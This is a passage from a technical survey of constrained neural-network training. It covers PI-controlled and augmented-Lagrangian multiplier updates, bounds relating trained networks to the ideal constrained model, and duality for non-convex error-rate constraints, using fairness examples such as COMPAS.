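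They also trained a network on the Adult data to give ten groups, defined by race and gender, equal rates of positive predictions. Without constraints, the largest violation was 20%. Plain updates and PI control both reduced it to about 1.7%, but training accuracy was 92.4% with PI control and 89% with plain updates. To get the PI control result, they had to replace the excess in the κ term with a slow moving average, because otherwise the term amplified noise and made the multipliers unstable.

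The gain was clearer when Sohrabi and colleagues limited each of several layers in an image classifier to 30% density. Plain updates left the layers between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, with a test accuracy of 84.1%. PI control kept them between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above, and accuracy rose to 86.2%. The extra sparsity, which the constraint did not require, had evidently lowered accuracy. Resetting each multiplier to zero once its constraint has slack also prevented the overshoot and gave an accuracy of 85.3%, but a noisy measurement can trigger the reset at the wrong time. For tuning, Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a large κ and then trying several values of η, though too large a κ leaves the network over the limit.

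### The augmented Lagrangian

Damping alone doesn't explain why Ramirez and colleagues' damped updates solved the cosine problem, where the ordinary Lagrangian has no minimum at the solution. The explanation comes from the augmented Lagrangian, a method from 1969 that adds curvature around the limit. With eᵢ again for each constraint's excess and a penalty coefficient α > 0, it is

L_α(θ, λ) = R₀(θ) + (1/2α) Σᵢ [max(0, λᵢ + αeᵢ)² − λᵢ²].

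For a constraint that the network violates or only just meets, the added term is λᵢeᵢ + (α/2)eᵢ², the usual multiplier term plus a squared penalty. Once the slack exceeds λᵢ/α, the term is constant, so it no longer pushes the network away from the limit. A squared penalty without a multiplier always leaves some violation, as the earlier example with weight w showed. Here the multiplier holds the network at the limit, so adding the squared penalty does not change the solution.

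The classical algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Minimise L_α over θ with the multipliers fixed.
2. Replace each λᵢ with max(0, λᵢ + αeᵢ).
3. Increase α if the violations have not shrunk enough.

For large networks, one gradient step replaces the full minimisation. That step weights each constraint's gradient by max(0, λᵢ + αeᵢ) instead of λᵢ. The multiplier update then has its own step size η, no larger than α:

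λᵢ ← (1 − η/α)λᵢ + (η/α) max(0, λᵢ + αeᵢ).

When λᵢ + αeᵢ is positive, this reduces to the familiar λᵢ + ηeᵢ.

In the cosine example, the optimal multiplier is 0.577. The table gives the height of each function at that multiplier.

| x | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented, α = 2 | Augmented, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.711 | 0.917 | 0.967 |
| π/6 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| π/2 | 0.289 | 0.539 | 0.914 |

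The value at π/6 stays the same for every α, because the excess there is zero. The second derivative at π/6 is −1.155 for the ordinary Lagrangian, and the penalty adds 0.75α. The point is therefore a local minimum when α is above 1.54, and gradient descent can reach it if it starts nearby. It is the global minimum when α is above 4.62, so the dual value equals 0.866 and the duality gap is zero.

PI control produces the same curvature without changing the loss. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) starts from optimistic updates, a method from game theory that uses the latest change in the gradient to anticipate the next one. For multipliers, these updates are the simple PI rule above. Over many steps, the terms κ(e_t − e_{t−1}) sum to κe_t minus a constant set at the start. The constraint's weight in training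 is therefore a running total of past excesses plus κe_t, the same weight the augmented Lagrangian uses with α = κ.

For constraints that require an exact value, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods produce identical networks at every step if their starting values match. For upper limits, the steps can differ because the methods replace negative values with zero at different points, but both still converge to the same solutions when they start close enough. With large enough α or κ and small enough step sizes, the methods converge only to solutions, and these include every strict local solution that satisfies standard regularity conditions.

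The equivalence holds only if the network takes exactly one gradient step per multiplier update. If it takes several, the multiplier stays fixed after the first, so the later steps minimise the ordinary Lagrangian. In the cosine example, this sends x towards one of the ends. Developers who take several steps between multiplier updates should therefore add the squared penalty to the loss itself.

### Guarantees for the last iterate, and their price

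Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, apply the augmented Lagrangian to constrained learning and prove that the last iterate can be enough. Their first theorem says that the duality gap is zero if four conditions hold:

- the main risk has a lower bound;
- the set of allowed parameters is closed;
- the network and the losses are continuous, with bounded losses;
- the parameters that nearly solve the problem, with slightly relaxed limits, form a closed and bounded set.

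The proof that finite multipliers and a finite penalty coefficient achieve this assumes three more conditions at the solution: the risks are twice differentiable, the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, and the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction that the constraints leave open. Networks with smooth activations can meet the first condition, but ReLU networks generally do not. The third is harder to defend for large networks because many parameter settings usually compute the same function, which makes some directions flat. The assumption of a closed and bounded set is also hard to defend, although capping the size of the weights would satisfy it.

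The networks come to satisfy the constraints on the training data if each retraining gets ever closer to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, and the multipliers and penalty coefficient approach their optimal values with some margin in the coefficient. If the multipliers also stay bounded, the networks' main loss approaches the constrained optimum. A developer can then stop late in training and keep the current network instead of using a mixture.

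Boero and colleagues also conclude that the problem is PACC learnable. Let ζ be the largest gap between any risk and its average over the sample. The solution then exceeds each limit by at most ζ, and its main risk differs from the optimum by at most (2 + Λ)ζ + Amζ². Here Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers on the true distribution or on the sample, whichever is larger, m is the number of constraints, and A is proportional to the penalty coefficient. Both errors vanish as the sample grows, whereas earlier guarantees contained a constant that did not. But the optimum here is the best result within the chosen network family, so the theorem does not bound the distance to the best constrained model in a larger class of functions.

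Boero and colleagues' experiment uses COMPAS, again with limits on how much predictions may change with gender or race. With the same settings, the augmented method had smoother multipliers than ordinary Lagrangian training, and its last iterate was slightly more accurate and met the constraints better. The share of predictions that flip when the recorded gender changes fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. Boero and colleagues don't name the model behind the 7.6%, but it is more likely the last iterate of ordinary Lagrangian training than the unconstrained model, because the figure directly follows a comparison with that iterate. A random mixture of the ordinary method's iterates did about as well as the augmented method's last iterate, which suggests that the gain came from removing the oscillation.

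Rahimi and colleagues object that the penalty coefficient needs tuning alongside the multipliers and can make the problem ill-conditioned, so that the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others. In the running example, (x − 2)² with x ≤ 1, setting the coefficient to α = 18 and retraining fully after each multiplier update moves x from 1.1 to 1.01 to 1.001, so the error shrinks tenfold per update. But the penalty also raises the curvature from 2 to 20, which reduces the largest stable gradient step from 1 to 0.1. In a network, a step small enough to be stable in the constrained directions can be far too small for the others.

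Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien accept that the right coefficient depends on the unknown solution. They suggest the classical schedule, which raises the coefficient only when violations stop shrinking, and show on small problems that the same schedule works for κ. Tuning α is still less of a problem than tuning a fixed penalty weight, because a wrong weight moves the minimum to a different model, while a wrong α affects only whether and how fast training reaches the solution.

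## How close the trained network comes to the ideal constrained model

The ideal constrained model is the function in a large class F that has the lowest main risk on the true distribution among those that satisfy the constraints. Even a perfect optimiser finds only the best feasible network of one architecture, and some other function in F might achieve a lower main loss under the same constraints. For convex losses, there are bounds on how far a network trained with multipliers can be from the ideal, in both main risk and constraint values. Sampling error adds to these bounds, and error rates need a separate argument because they are not convex.

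### The same problem over functions

A problem that isn't convex in a network's parameters can still be convex in the function the network computes. For example, the two-layer network f(x) = θ₁θ₂x computes f(x) = x when (θ₁, θ₂) is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Averaging the outputs of these two networks gives x again, but averaging their parameters gives (0, 0), which returns zero for every input.

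If the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, then each risk is convex in the function, even if it is not convex in the parameters. This is because when the outputs of two functions are averaged, the loss on each example is at most the average of their two losses, so the same holds for the risks. The counterfactual invariance constraint is also convex in the function, because the KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments.

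If F contains every weighted average of its members, minimising the main risk over F subject to the constraints is a convex problem. It has no duality gap if some function in F is strictly feasible. The network problem is the same, except that it allows only functions the network can represent. Elenter and colleagues note that the smallest suitable F is the closed convex hull of the network family, which contains all weighted averages of its networks' outputs and the limits of such averages. Wide networks come close to covering this class. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Learning Samples Importance* that a wider network can contain several smaller ones and combine their outputs in its last layer.

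When risks are convex in a model's outputs, averaging the outputs of the networks in a mixture is an alternative to drawing one network at random. The averaged model's risk is no higher than the mixture's average risk, so it meets any limit that the mixture meets on average. It also gives the same person the same answer every time. This guarantee does not cover limits on error rates, which are not convex. Each prediction requires running all the networks, but the linear programme described earlier keeps their number to at most m + 1.

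### What the theory assumes

The theory measures the distance between two functions by how much their outputs differ over the data. Elenter and colleagues use the root mean square difference.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz losses, constant M | Moving a function by a distance d changes each risk by at most Md |
| Strongly convex main risk, constant μ₀ | Moving a distance d from the minimum raises the risk by at least μ₀d²/2 |
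| Strict feasibility | Some function satisfies every constraint with room to spare |
| Parametrisation gap ν | Every function in F has a network within distance ν |
| Smooth risks, constant β | Moving a distance d changes each risk's gradient by at most βd |
| Independent constraint gradients, constant σ | No combination of the constraints' gradients, with squared weights adding up to 1, is shorter than σ |

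Cross-entropy fits the first two assumptions only if predictions stay away from certainty. Its slope with respect to the predicted probability of the correct class grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. Its slope with respect to the score before the sigmoid is at most 1, but its curvature shrinks as predictions become more certain, falling to 0.000045 at a score of 10.

The parametrisation gap depends on the network's size. Elenter and colleagues contrast a hidden layer of 10 units with one of 1,000, which can represent far more of the functions in F. If F is a class of continuous functions, enough units can bring ν below any positive number, but this does not give the value of ν for a particular network. Chamon and Ribeiro define ν by the largest difference, on any input, between a function in F and the network's approximation of it. They need this definition for pointwise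 constraints, but show that the average difference is enough for constraints on averages.

Independence of the constraint gradients is the hardest condition to justify. Suppose a developer limits the difference in average score between two groups in both directions. The gradients of the two constraints are exact opposites, so they sum to zero. Then σ = 0, and any bound that divides by σ is infinite. Textbook versions of the condition avoid this because they cover only the binding constraints, and the upper and lower limits can't both bind if they differ. Elenter and colleagues apply the condition to all constraints. They acknowledge that developers have less control over this condition than over the others, and suggest that a stronger form of strict feasibility might replace it.

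### The bound on the duality gap

Let Q* be the main risk of the ideal model and G(λ) the dual function over F. As before, P* is the lowest main risk of any network that meets the constraints, g(λ) is the dual function over networks, and D* is the maximum of g(λ). ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers.

Chamon and Ribeiro compare the network problem with an ideal problem whose limits are all stricter by Mν. The argument has three steps:

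1. Let φ̃ solve the stricter problem. Some network lies within ν of φ̃, so each of its risks is at most Mν higher. This network therefore satisfies the original limits, which gives P* ≤ R₀(φ̃) + Mν.
2. The stricter problem has no duality gap. If its optimal multipliers are λ̃, then R₀(φ̃) = G(λ̃) + Mν‖λ̃‖₁, where the last term comes from moving every limit by Mν.
3. Networks are a subset of F, so minimising the Lagrangian over networks can't give a lower value than minimising it over F. This gives G(λ̃) ≤ g(λ̃) ≤ D*.

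Combining the three gives

P* − D* ≤ Mν(1 + ‖λ̃‖₁).

Chamon and Ribeiro used this comparison to bound the distance between D* and Q*, and Chamon and colleagues turned it into a bound on the duality gap. Since G(λ̃) is also at most Q*, all three values lie close together:

Q* ≤ D* ≤ P* ≤ Q* + Mν(1 + ‖λ̃‖₁).

With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that add up to 4, the best feasible network has a main risk at most 0.05 above that of the ideal model. Boero and colleagues proved a guarantee for the augmented Lagrangian relative to the best network. For convex losses, adding Mν(1 + ‖λ̃‖₁), which is 0.05 in this example, to their guarantee gives a bound relative to the ideal model.

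A strictly feasible model gives an upper bound on the multipliers. Suppose a network f′ stays below every limit by at least ξ. Its Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is at most R₀(f′) − ξ‖λ‖₁, and D* can't be higher than that. Nor can D* be lower than the unconstrained minimum, which is g(0). Therefore

‖λ‖₁ ≤ (R₀(f′) − min R₀)/ξ.

If f′ has a main risk of 0.40 and slack of 0.05, and the unconstrained minimum is 0.30, the multipliers add up to at most 2. Chamon and colleagues use the simpler bound B/ξ, where B is the largest possible loss. With B = 1, this gives a much looser bound of 20 here. The same argument bounds λ̃ if we measure the slack from the stricter limits.

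### From the value to the constraints

A small duality gap doesn't guarantee that training returns a feasible network. Chamon and colleagues prove that at least one network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers is feasible, but other minimisers may not be, and training could return any of them. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) gives the same warning, although in its experiments, taking a single gradient step between multiplier updates produced feasible models with good main losses.

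Strong convexity removes this ambiguity in the ideal problem. Only one function, φ(λ), minimises the Lagrangian over F at given multipliers λ. At the ideal problem's optimal multipliers, λ°, that function is the ideal model φ*. Because the minimiser is unique, the dual function G has no kinks, and its slope in each multiplier is the amount by which φ(λ) exceeds the corresponding limit.

Theorem 3.1 of Elenter and colleagues extends part of this to networks. Let λ* be the optimal multipliers of the network problem and f any network that minimises the Lagrangian there. For every constraint,

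|Rᵢ(f) − Rᵢ(φ*)| ≤ M[1 + (M/σ)(β/μ₀)(1 + Δ)] √(2mMν(1 + ‖λ*‖₁)/μ₀),

where m is the number of constraints and Δ is the larger of ‖λ*‖₁ and ‖λ°‖₁. The ideal model is feasible, so f exceeds no limit by more than this amount. The bound also restricts how far f can fall below a limit that the ideal model only just meets.

With one constraint, ν = 0.01, ‖λ*‖₁ = Δ = 4 and the other constants equal to 1, the constraint bound is 6 × √0.1, or about 1.9, which is too large to be informative for a loss between 0 and 1. The bound on the duality gap was 0.05 with the same constants. Reducing ν to 0.000001 lowers the constraint bound to 0.019.

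This bound shrinks only with the square root of ν, whereas the bound on the duality gap shrinks in proportion to ν. Reducing this bound tenfold therefore requires reducing ν a hundredfold, which can require a much larger network. For example, suppose F consists of weighted averages of hidden units. A network of K units drawn at random from such an average typically approximates it with an error proportional to 1/√K, so reducing ν a hundredfold requires 10,000 times as many units.

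The theorem's bound on the main risk of f includes the constraint bound multiplied by ‖λ*‖₁, so it also shrinks only with the square root of ν. At ν = 0.000001, the duality gap is at most 0.000005, but the main risk of f may differ from P* by about 0.076. A network can lower its main risk by slightly exceeding a limit, and the multipliers measure how much the risk falls.

### The proof

The proof compares both f and φ* with φ(λ*), the function that minimises the Lagrangian over F at the network's multipliers λ*. For any multipliers λ, some network lies within ν of φ(λ), and its Lagrangian is at most Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁) higher than that of φ(λ). So g(λ) exceeds G(λ) by at most this amount. Let h be this bound at λ*. In the example with ν = 0.01, h is 0.05.

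**The change in multipliers.** Since λ* maximises g, g(λ*) is at least g(λ°), which is at least G(λ°). G(λ*) is at most h below g(λ*), so it is at most h below G(λ°), the maximum of G. If G curves downwards by at least μ_g in every direction, λ* is at most √(2h/μ_g) from λ°. If the slope of G also changes by at most β_g per unit of distance, the slopes at the two points differ by at most β_g√(2h/μ_g). These slopes are the amounts by which the constraint values of φ(λ*) and φ* exceed their limits, so the same bound applies to the difference between those constraint values.

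Elenter and colleagues derive the two curvature constants from the assumptions:

μ_g = μ₀σ²/(β²(1 + Δ)²) and β_g = √m M²/μ₀.

Independent gradients ensure that μ_g is positive. Without them, the dual function could be flat in some direction, and λ* could be far from λ° even though the function has nearly the same value at both. In the example, μ_g = 1/25 and β_g = 1, so the change in multipliers adds 1.58 to the bound.

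**The change in function class.** We now hold the multipliers at λ* and compare f with φ(λ*). Let v(u) be the lowest main risk that a function in F can achieve with constraint values of at most u. In a plot of v, a plane with slope −λ* touches the surface from below at φ(λ*). The network f lies on or above the surface, and it is at most h above the plane because its Lagrangian exceeds that of φ(λ*) by at most h. Where the constraint values are a distance d from those of φ(λ*), the surface is at least d²/(2β_g) above the plane. So the constraint values of f and φ(λ*) differ by at most √(2β_g h), which is 0.32 in the example.

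The two contributions add up to 1.90. Five-sixths of the bound comes from the change in multipliers, the only part that needs independent gradients.

### A case small enough to check

The running example, minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, shows how loose these bounds can be. Suppose F contains every constant output from 0 to 2, and the network can produce only 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 1.99. Every number in F is then within ν = 0.01 of a possible output.

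The ideal model outputs 1, with a main risk of 1 and a multiplier of 2. The best feasible network outputs 0.99, with a main risk of 1.0201. At λ = 2 the Lagrangian equals (x − 1)² + 1, so the networks that output 0.99 and 1.01 tie at 1.0001. This is the dual value, which is 0.02 below the best feasible network's main risk, so the duality gap is 0.02. The network that outputs 0.99 meets the limit, while the other exceeds it by 0.01. The average of their outputs is 1, the ideal model's output.

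The steepest slope of (x − 2)² on this range has magnitude 4, so M = 4. The stricter limit is 0.96 and its multiplier is 2.08, so the bound on the duality gap is 0.04 × (1 + 2.08), or 0.12, which is six times the actual gap. The dual function λ − λ²/4 has a curvature of 1/2 everywhere, so μ_g and β_g can both be 1/2. The constraint bound is then 0.69, which is 69 times the actual error.

### Tighter bounds

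The independence condition turns out to be unnecessary. The ideal model is feasible, so its Lagrangian at λ* is at most Q*. The lowest Lagrangian at λ* is G(λ*), which is at most h below Q*. By strong convexity, φ* is therefore within √(2h/μ₀) of φ(λ*). The same argument puts f within √(2h/μ₀) of φ(λ*), because its Lagrangian is also at most h above the minimum. The constraint values of f and φ* then differ by at most

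2M√(2h/μ₀).

In the example with ν = 0.01, this is 0.63 instead of 1.9.

The theorem in *Learning Samples Importance* reduces to the same expression when there is no sampling error, and it does not assume independent gradients. It covers pointwise constraints and bounds the average amount by which inputs exceed their limits. For non-convex models, Boero and colleagues had proved three months earlier, in *Everywhere Learning*, only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian comes close to satisfying such constraints. The newer theorem applies to whichever minimiser training returns, but it requires the main loss to be strongly convex.

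It also allows a second model to predict each example's multiplier, instead of storing one multiplier per training example. If the predicted multipliers come within ν_Φ of the optimal ones on average, the error in the dual value grows by Bν_Φ, where B is again the largest possible loss. This term enters the violation bound under the square root, so an error of 0.001 in the dual value can add more than 0.001 to the bound.

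Assuming that the risks are smooth can remove the square root of ν from the constraint bound. Elenter and colleagues make this assumption, and their proof takes the derivative of the Lagrangian to be zero at φ(λ). The Lagrangian of a network at distance ν from φ(λ*) is then at most β(1 + ‖λ*‖₁)ν²/2 higher than at φ(λ*). Using this limit as h makes h proportional to ν², and therefore makes the constraint bound proportional to ν. It reduces h from 0.05 to 0.00025 and the constraint bound from 0.63 to 0.045.

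In the running example, h is exactly ν². The constraint has a slope of 1 and μ₀ = 2, so the bound is 0.02, only twice the actual error. If φ(λ*) lies on the edge of F, for instance because F caps the predictions, the derivative may not be zero, and then only the square-root bound is available.

### Imperfect training

These bounds assume that training finds the optimal multipliers and a global minimum of the Lagrangian. Elenter and colleagues relax both assumptions by adding ρ + ηS²/2 to h. As before, ρ is the error left by each retraining, and ηS²/2 comes from updating the multipliers in finite steps.

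The amount that imperfect training adds to h can be much larger than the rest of h. At ν = 0.000001, h is 0.000005 and the bound in Theorem 3.1 is 0.019. If imperfect training adds 0.001 to h, the bound rises to 0.27. Making an already rich network larger then barely improves the guarantee unless the optimiser also becomes more accurate. ρ is the distance from a global minimum, which can rarely be measured for a deep network. Chamon and Ribeiro justify the assumption by citing evidence that gradient descent often finds good minima in practice.

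Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a limit on its loss on attacked images. The multiplier on that limit rose above 200 early in training, then fell to between 0 and 0.5. They then continued training the network on the ordinary loss alone. It became less robust, but remained more robust than a network trained on that loss from a random start. The ordinary loss evidently has several minima with different levels of robustness, and the path of training affects which one the network reaches.

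Strong convexity does not always rule this out. It forces all near-minimisers to be close together, but the main risk averages only over unaltered images, and two networks can agree on those while disagreeing on attacked ones. *Learning Samples Importance* therefore requires strong convexity in the distance that controls the constraint losses, which a main loss computed on different inputs may not provide.

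Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a root mean square difference of 0.01 over the whole population can be a difference of 0.1 within the group. M for that group's risk can therefore be ten times as large when measured against the population-wide distance. Because M also enters h, a tenfold increase in M multiplies the square-root bound that holds without the independence condition by about 32.

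### The COMPAS experiment

Elenter and colleagues tested this theory with the COMPAS experiment described earlier. The average KL divergence for each change of gender or race had to stay below 0.001. They trained a two-layer network with 64 sigmoid units for 400 iterations.

An unconstrained network was slightly more accurate than the constrained models, but its predictions depended more on gender and race. The last iterate did about as well as a random mixture of late iterates.

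This agrees with the theory, in which all near-minimisers of the Lagrangian are close to the same ideal model. However, the ideal model is unknown for this dataset, so the comparison doesn't measure the distance to it, and the last iterate and the mixture could both be far from it.

Elenter and colleagues also found that increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest constraint violation of the last iterate by up to a factor of ten. This decrease is the theory's least obvious prediction. A richer network should represent the ideal model better, and here it also made the constrained problem easier to solve.

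The experiments varied capacity by passing the data through a fixed random linear map into fewer dimensions, not by changing the number of hidden units. This narrows the range of functions the model can compute from the original data, but it also mixes gender and race with the other features, so changing someone's recorded gender may shift every input the network receives. Lower-capacity models may therefore have had a harder invariance task as well as a larger ν. Varying only the network's width would separate the two effects.

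The experiment also supports the predicted direction more than the predicted rate. A tenfold fall in violation would correspond to a hundredfold fall in ν under the square-root bound, or a tenfold fall under the smooth version. Nobody estimated ν, so the result can't show which of the two bounds fits better.

### Unknown constants and strict limits

A developer can rarely calculate any of these bounds for a real network. Chamon and colleagues say that M and ν are often hard to estimate. Chamon and Ribeiro say that the multipliers in their bound come from a version of the problem defined on the true distribution, and that standard estimates of the multipliers' size are often too loose to be informative. The multipliers from training are a rough substitute, and they can still be oscillating when training stops.

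Comparing networks of different sizes gives indirect evidence about ν. If doubling the width while keeping the constraint limits fixed leaves the main loss and the constraint values unchanged, the parametrisation gap is probably not the main source of error. If both improve, the smaller network was probably too restrictive, although the larger one may have been easier to train. A larger network needs more data to keep sampling error down, so with a small dataset a smaller network may come closer to the ideal model despite its larger ν.

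Strict limits weaken the guarantees because they raise the multipliers. At ν = 0.000001, increasing the sum of the multipliers from 4 to 16 raises the bound in Theorem 3.1 from 0.019 to 0.10. The square-root bound that needs no independence condition rises only from 0.006 to 0.012.

A strict invariance limit also makes σ small. Near zero, the KL divergence behaves like a squared difference d². The constraint d² ≤ c has a gradient of 2√c at its boundary, which is 0.063 for c = 0.001. With M = 1, the factor M/σ in Theorem 3.1 is then about 16, and it grows without bound as c approaches zero.

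## Error rates and other non-convex requirements

The bounds in the previous section require losses that are convex in the network's outputs, and error rates are not convex. Suppose a bank accepts applicants who score 0.5 or more, and two networks score an applicant who would repay. The first gives 0.2, which would lead the bank to wrongly reject the applicant, and the second gives 0.7, which is correct, so their average error is 0.5. Averaging their scores gives 0.45, so the bank would still reject the applicant and the error is 1. With a convex loss, the loss of the averaged score could not exceed the average of the two losses.

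Any quantity that counts decisions behaves this way, including recall (the true positive rate) and coverage (the share of cases in which the model gives an answer). A larger network does not help, because the count still jumps at the cut-off. Convex surrogates help only partly. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the theory of when minimising a convex surrogate also minimises the error rate does not extend to constraints.

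### Splicing two classifiers

The duality gap can still be zero. Suppose the constraint value must not exceed 0.2 and there are two classifiers, each with the same expected losses on every input.

| Model | Main risk | Constraint value | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.2λ |
| Classifier 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 − 0.2λ |
| Classifier 1 on half the inputs, 2 on the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

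With only the two classifiers, classifier 2 is the only feasible choice, so the lowest main risk is 0.3. The smaller of their two Lagrangians is largest at λ = 0.5, where it equals 0.2, leaving a gap of 0.1. The splice in the third row removes this gap. If one feature is continuous, a model can use classifier 1 below that feature's median and classifier 2 above it, which meets the limit exactly without randomness. Using classifier 1 on more of the inputs would break the limit, so 0.2 is the lowest main risk of any feasible splice, and it equals the dual value.

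Losses usually vary between inputs, and one half of the inputs may contain most of a classifier's mistakes. The division then has to halve four numbers at once: the main risk and constraint value of classifier 1, and the same two for classifier 2. Lyapunov's convexity theorem, from 1940, guarantees that such a division exists if no single input has positive probability. Each region Z of the inputs contributes some amount to each of the four numbers, and the theorem implies that the points given by all possible regions form a convex set. An empty Z gives (0, 0, 0, 0), and a Z that contains every input gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0), so some Z gives the point halfway between them, (0.05, 0.2, 0.15, 0). Using classifier 1 on that Z and classifier 2 elsewhere gives a main risk of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2 and a constraint value of 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. When losses are uneven, another division may do better, which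 also lowers the dual value.

The same argument works for any two functions in any proportion. The achievable combinations of main risk and constraint values therefore form a convex set, even though the losses are not convex. If some function is also strictly feasible, this is enough to make the duality gap zero. The argument has two conditions:

- No single input has positive probability.
- The class allows splicing: for any two functions in it and any region Z, it also contains the function that equals one of them on Z and the other elsewhere.

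The earlier loan example did not meet the first condition. The classifier could not tell the members of group A apart, so half of all applicants shared one input, and only a random choice could reduce the error from 1/2 to 3/8. If the records included the exact time of each application, a fixed rule could also reach 3/8 by accepting the members of A who applied in even-numbered milliseconds. Lyapunov's theorem removes the need for randomness, but the fixed rule can be as arbitrary as a coin toss, and applicants are unlikely to find it fairer.

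Many real records consist of categories and whole numbers, so different people often have the same input. These shared inputs matter little if each one is rare. By the linear programming argument used earlier for mixtures, the best random choice between two classifiers under m constraints needs to be random on at most m inputs. Using just one of the classifiers on each of those inputs changes any error rate by at most the combined probability of those inputs.

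### Guarantees for classification

Chamon and colleagues use this argument to extend their theory to non-convex losses. They assume that there are finitely many classes, that no single input has positive probability within a class, and that the closed convex hull of the network family allows splicing. With high probability, the dual value computed from samples then differs from the best feasible main risk by at most

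(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ),

where ζ is the largest sampling error of any risk and Δ bounds the sum of the multipliers. The earlier guarantee that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian is feasible also carries over, up to the sampling error. With M = 2, ν = ζ = 0.01 and Δ = 4, the first bound is 0.15.

This bound does not apply directly to error rates, because it requires losses that change gradually with the output. For error rates, Chamon and colleagues train on a sigmoid σ of steepness a, and assume that no training example scores within τ of the cut-off. The network that minimises the smoothed Lagrangian then comes within 2‖λ‖₁(1 − σ(τ)) of the lowest true Lagrangian. If τ = 0.1 and the multipliers add up to 1, the steepness of 8 that they used on COMPAS gives a bound of 0.62, which is too large to be useful. A steepness of 50 reduces it to 0.013, but produces the tiny gradients described earlier.

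A random mixture of all T iterates needs far weaker assumptions. It exceeds each limit by at most the sampling error plus 2C/(ηT), where C bounds the multipliers and η is their step size. This bound holds for discontinuous losses and for model classes that do not allow splicing.

The COMPAS classifier came close to the required rates even though it was a logistic model, which is much too simple to represent most splices. It did so largely by changing how it used race. Being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30% in the unconstrained model and lowered them by 40% in the constrained one. This change has the same effect as giving each group its own cut-off, so it raises the same legal question about using race in a decision.

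Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) proved a zero duality gap for some function classes that do not allow splicing, such as continuous functions. Chamon and colleagues had handled regression separately from classification, by approximating it with ever finer classification problems. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (Kalogerias, 2023) covers both together with fewer assumptions, using an extension of Lyapunov's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

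### Rich enough to splice, simple enough to learn

A class that allows splicing is very large. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the class contains the constant predictions 0 and 1. It must then also contain the striped patterns that alternate between 0 and 1 on halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Any two of these patterns disagree on half of the inputs. A network family that came within ν of every pattern, for some ν below 1/4, would need infinitely many networks whose outputs differ from one another by at least 1/2 − 2ν on average. A fixed architecture with continuous activations and bounded weights cannot produce infinitely many such networks.

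For such a family, ν is therefore at least 1/4. With M = 2 and Δ = 4, the bound of Chamon and colleagues is at least 2.5, which is too large to be informative for a loss between 0 and 1. The actual gap can be much smaller, because their proof only requires some network to be close to one function, the solution of a slightly stricter problem. In the example of the two classifiers, that function can have a single jump. But a developer can't know in advance how many jumps the solution of a real problem needs.

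Rahimi and colleagues describe this as a conflict between duality, which works better with large model classes, and learning from samples, which works better with small ones. They define the ideal problem over a very large class of kernel models but train within a smaller part of it that grows with the sample size.

With a Gaussian kernel, these models are smooth functions, so their splices are generally not in the class. But kernel models can approximate any splice as closely as desired, on average. If the losses change gradually with the output, the dual function is then the same as for the larger class containing all the splices, and the duality gap is zero, with no approximation error ν.

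Limiting each model's norm, a measure of its size and roughness, to a radius Q keeps learning possible. The sampling error is roughly proportional to Q/√n for n samples, so it still shrinks toward zero if Q grows without limit but more slowly than √n. For example, if Q = n^(1/4), increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million raises Q from 10 to 100 and lowers Q/√n from 0.1 to 0.01.

The dual value computed from samples then converges to the best feasible main risk. If models of moderate norm come close enough to minimising the Lagrangian, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. However, for any learning method and sample size n, there is a distribution on which the main risk exceeds the optimum by at least 1/16 with probability at least 1/7. Rahimi and colleagues prove this with a constraint that every model satisfies,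 so the difficulty comes from the size of the model class.

Error rates motivate much of this work, but the theorems require bounded losses that change gradually with the output. They therefore cover an error rate only after a ramp or sigmoid has replaced the jump between correct and incorrect.

### From the optimal value to a feasible model

Training has to return a model as well as a value. As in the cosine example, the dual function may have a kink at the optimal multipliers. A slope at that kink may be an average of several models' excesses that no single model has.

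Rahimi and colleagues measure this problem with the closure-realisation gap. Each slope at the optimum is some distance from the closest constraint values that a minimiser achieves, and the gap is the largest such distance. If classifiers 1 and 2 are the only models, the slopes at λ = 0.5 range from −0.2 to 0.2. The classifiers match the two ends, but a slope of 0 is 0.2 away from both, so the gap is 0.2. Adding splices of the two classifiers reduces the gap to zero.

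The gap is always zero for a class that contains all splices. For kernel models, it is zero if the dual function has only one slope at the optimum, because every minimiser then has the same constraint values. This happens, for instance, if almost every input has a single prediction that minimises its part of the Lagrangian.

The closure-realisation gap can be positive when predictions tie. Rahimi and colleagues construct a problem on the interval from 0 to 1 in which two constant predictions tie for the lowest Lagrangian on every input. A smooth model that switches between them must pass through worse predictions. It can come arbitrarily close to the lowest Lagrangian by switching steeply enough, but only the two constants reach it. One of the constants violates the constraint by 1/4, which is also the size of the gap, and training may return that constant however large the sample. If the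 permitted norm grew faster, the trained models could approximate splices and the violation would be smaller, but Rahimi and colleagues do not determine how fast.

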